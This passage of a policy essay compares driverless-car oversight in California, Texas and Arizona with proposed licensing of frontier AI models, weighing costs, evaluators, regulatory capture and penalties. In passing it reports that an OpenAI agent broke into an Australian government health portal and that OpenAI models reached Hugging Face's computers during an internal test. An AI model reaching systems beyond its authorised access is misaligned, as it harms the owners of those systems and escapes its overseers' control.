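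### Thin review and safe cars

Weak oversight has not necessarily meant dangerous cars. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through that June and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At the rough national rate of 0.74 injuries per million miles, human drivers would have injured about 200 people over that distance. If injuries fell as much as crashes, Waymo's cars prevented about 160 injuries. Years of extra review might have caused more injuries than they prevented.

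The figure suggests that a careful company can do well under agencies that check little, but it doesn't show how a careless one would do. Uber and Cruise also faced light review, and an Uber car killed a pedestrian and a Cruise car dragged another. Waymo produced the analysis itself, and a good average can hide a specific fault, such as driving into lanes where road crews are working. The figure also doesn't show that strict rules were unnecessary. Waymo runs closely related software everywhere, so people in Texas may benefit from work the company did to meet California's requirements.

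Averages are less useful for AI because the worst harms would be rare. Injury crashes are common enough that 270 million miles can give a meaningful rate. Suppose that developers had released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe. By the formula used earlier for crash-free miles, the risk could still be as high as 3/50, or 6% per release, at 95% confidence. That bound holds only if the next model is no riskier than the last 50, but it will probably be more capable than all of them.

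### What would be easier with AI

An AI licensing office would have few applicants, and they could afford to fund it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026).

Suppose that five companies each submit six models a year, and that each review takes ten people 30 days. By the same arithmetic as for the FAA's queue, the average number of reviews in progress would be:

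(30 ÷ 365) × 30 ≈ 2.5 reviews, or about 25 people.

These people would cost about $12 million a year, at $500,000 each including computing and offices. The Commerce Department's testing centre receives less, at $10 million a year. But even an office as expensive as Britain's, at about $80 million, would cost each of the five companies $16 million. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 3.2% of it, and larger companies would pay a much smaller share.

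The estimate depends on what needs a permit. If companies also needed a permit to start training a model and another to use it internally, the number of reviews could triple, and the office would need about 74 people. It would also need some spare staff because companies tend to release models close together.

AI companies would have a reason to stay on good terms with the office. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares AI licensing with the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. It explains that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's trust for its next approval. AI companies replace their products faster than drug companies do. Cruise had less to gain from a good reputation with the utilities commission, because it mostly needed one approval and then permission to expand.

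AI tools could also help reviewers. A model could compare a company's safety framework with its previous version, find claims without evidence, and write new test questions. The FAA is already using such tools for drone waivers. But an AI office might have to use a model made by one of its applicants, and that model could share the faults it was supposed to find. Using models from two rival companies would reduce that problem, as would having people check a random sample of the results.

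### What would be harder

Investigators already struggle to keep up with changes in driving software, and AI models change faster. In Britain's tests, models took over the hardest network within eight months of first beating a small one. If a review took 617 days, the average for NHTSA's evaluations, the developer would probably replace the model several times before the reviewers finished.

AI harms can also be less visible than a crash. Arizona suspended Uber's tests within eight days of a death on a public road, but the Australian government took about three months to learn that an OpenAI agent had broken into its health insurance portal. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators usually know where to look for harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate its probability from trials. Nobody has a comparable list of harms to look for in a new frontier model.

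Experts would also cost more for AI licensing than for vehicle permits. A motor vehicle department could have improved its review of Uber by hiring one person who had run safety for a trucking company. An AI office would need people who can design new tests every few months, and the companies that build the models will pay those people far more than the office would.

The most important difference from vehicles is that AI companies use their models before releasing them. A driverless car can hurt the public once it is on public roads, so a state can require a permit before it goes there. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's computers during an internal test, before a permit for public release would have applied.

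*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), an early proposal for AI licensing, suggested that governments might need to license the development of models as well as their deployment, because companies use models internally and thieves could steal one before its release. Before starting a training run, a developer could have to show that its security was good enough and that it had assessed the risks. The paper compared this with the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before test flights. California's testing permits for self-driving cars serve a similar purpose.

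A licence required only for release could miss the most dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Companies could keep using those models internally without applying for a release permit.

### The licensing debate since 2023

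Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licences were justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where other rules seemed inadequate, and that imposing them on the systems of 2023 could be excessive. They wanted governments to develop standards and tests soon. They also warned that a regulator with too little expertise was more vulnerable to capture, meaning it starts to serve the companies it regulates.

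*Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed approval scheme, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, among those who had backed AI licensing before the Senate.

One argument for a licence is that rich companies can ignore fines. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that technology companies often treat fines as a routine expense, whereas drug companies follow the rules because they cannot sell a drug without approval. Cruise's experience supports this. General Motors could easily afford the commission's $112,500 fine, but when Cruise lost its permits, all its driverless cars had to come off California's roads.

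Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted that a government could administer AI licensing. According to Stanford HAI's summary of their work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria for judging models, which would take months, if not years, to establish. The vehicle record suggests that this estimate was optimistic. California passed its first autonomous vehicle law in 2012, began requiring safety cases in 2026, and still has no agreed standard for judging them.

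They also warned that licensing could burden small developers, impede safety research and leave a few rich companies with more of the market. The vehicle cases provide little evidence on this, because California charges only $3,600 for a testing permit and Texas charges nothing for its authorization. Guha and colleagues had similar concerns about registration, disclosure and auditing, so using one of those instead of a licence would not avoid the problem.

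Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which companies must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether they may continue. The Texas authorization does not meet this definition because it requires no tests. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works only if the regulator can identify the product and the companies, measure the risks, and see that development and testing are taking place.

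Cars meet more of these conditions than AI models do. Each car has an identification number, although its software changes. One company may train an AI model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so it is harder to tell which version has approval or who is responsible for it. However, there are few frontier AI developers, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may be more feasible in an industry with few companies. They also recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

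Critics gained a new argument in 2026, when the government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. A licensing law could answer much of this complaint by requiring the government to publish its criteria. Waymo faces a milder version of this problem in California, where the department has not published the test its cars must pass to return to freeways.

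A licensing law would also have to survive in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may give algorithms or their outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation. The agency would need clear authority from Congress. Limited authority mattered in Texas, where the motor vehicle department refused to ask companies for their crash history because the statute did not let it.

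In a paper for the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre, Koonin separates the use of AI from its development. He argues that no single country can limit AI's capabilities, because hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries develop it. This seriously weakens the comparison with cars. California controls who drives on its roads, but an American licence would not stop a foreign company from publishing a powerful model for anyone to download. A licence could still cover the American companies that lead the field, which would be worthwhile while they remain ahead.

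Timing is difficult too. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. California acted early by writing rules for driverless cars before it had seen a robotaxi service, then waited, leaving them almost unchanged for eight years. An AI law could avoid this by requiring the agency to review its rules by a set deadline, perhaps once a year.

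### Amodei's plan and regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to worry about acting too early. In June 2026, he wrote that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that any detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of being ineffective. By November he thought it was time for a much stronger law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause and instead outlines legislation. The legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. These companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. The government or licensed outside evaluators would test models and could block releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.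 Companies would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. They could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

The plan covers the period before release, which an ordinary sales permit would miss. But the testers would have to decide whether a model is significantly more capable than the last one and whether its safety has kept up, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

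David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and modify.

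Anthropic does have an interest in the rules, since a company that helps write the tests can propose ones it already passes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

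But parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. The government could stop its training runs, and Amodei opposes shielding companies from state laws or lawsuits in return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but considers Anthropic's own safety practices "woefully inadequate". Critics like Mowshowitz worry that the law would require too little of Anthropic, while Sacks fears that it would overburden the company's smaller rivals.

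The two sides may disagree less about small companies than it seems. In October Sacks wrote that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. But the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal would exclude most startups, and Anthropic also wanted an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Congress could settle much of this dispute by keeping those financial thresholds in the law.

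The vehicle cases also show that industry influence can make rules too weak. Arizona's oversight committee promoted self-driving cars and never inspected Uber's tests. As a precaution against overly restrictive rules, the Texas governor's office reviewed whether the state's application rules would keep competitors out. An AI law could require a similar review by competition officials and a separate check of whether the rules would catch a dangerous model.

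Sacks would prefer to rely on product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The threat of lawsuits encourages caution without requiring an agency to judge each model. Amodei wants to keep liability but does not think it is enough. The vehicle record supports him, since injured people can spend years in court getting a company's evidence, according to the plaintiffs' lawyer Elise Sanguinetti. A catastrophe could also cause far more damage than any company could pay for.

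### Remedies

Funding is the easiest problem, and fees would solve it. California's testing fees would not pay for one senior engineer, but a handful of large AI developers could pay for a whole office. The fees should depend on a company's size and not on whether it gets its permit. If five companies paid equally and one left the market, the office would lose a fifth of its income, so it would need a reserve. Fees might also protect the office from cuts like those at NHTSA, but only if Congress let it spend the money without a new appropriation each year.

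Special hiring authority would let the office pay more than ordinary government salaries. Britain's institute shows that a public body can recruit more than 100 technical staff. But hiring more people did not by itself solve the delays at NHTSA's defects office, so an AI office would also need good managers and records. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating staff and requiring a waiting period before they work for a company they regulated. The wait would reduce the risk of capture but make recruitment harder, unless the office paid people during it.

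Outside evaluators could supply expertise that the office lacks, as Berkeley researchers did when California wrote its first rules. Cruise's example is less encouraging because the company itself hired the law firm that examined its conduct and the engineers who looked for the cause of the crash. Their work was useful, but the public had to trust people Cruise was paying.

The government should therefore choose the evaluator, even if the company pays through a fee. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their government agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more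 independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for now, but accrediting many private evaluators would make more sense if the number of applicants grew.

Placing staff inside companies would reduce an agency's reliance on company statements the most. Someone working inside Uber could have noticed when it cut its test crews from two people to one. At Cruise, an evaluator could have watched the full video on the first day instead of waiting for an agency to request it. Amodei compares such evaluators to bank supervisors, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a problem needs the right to report it to an agency that can act, and the company should not be able to end the arrangement.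 Evaluators who spend years with the same colleagues may also become too sympathetic to them, which is another reason to rotate them.

Penalties for incomplete disclosure would have most directly addressed the central failure in the Cruise case. Cruise's staff could stay silent about the dragging while the video froze, so the law should require companies to volunteer important facts about an incident. The law should also make false statements grounds for suspension, which Texas law does not clearly do.

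The size of the penalty also matters. California's maximum penalty under its AI law is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The European maximum of 3% of annual revenue, if calculated only as a percentage, would be $15 million for the same company and would rise with its revenue. A very large penalty might lead employees to consult lawyers before telling the agency anything, so the law could sharply reduce the penalty for a company that reports an incident within a day and corrects its account as it learns more.
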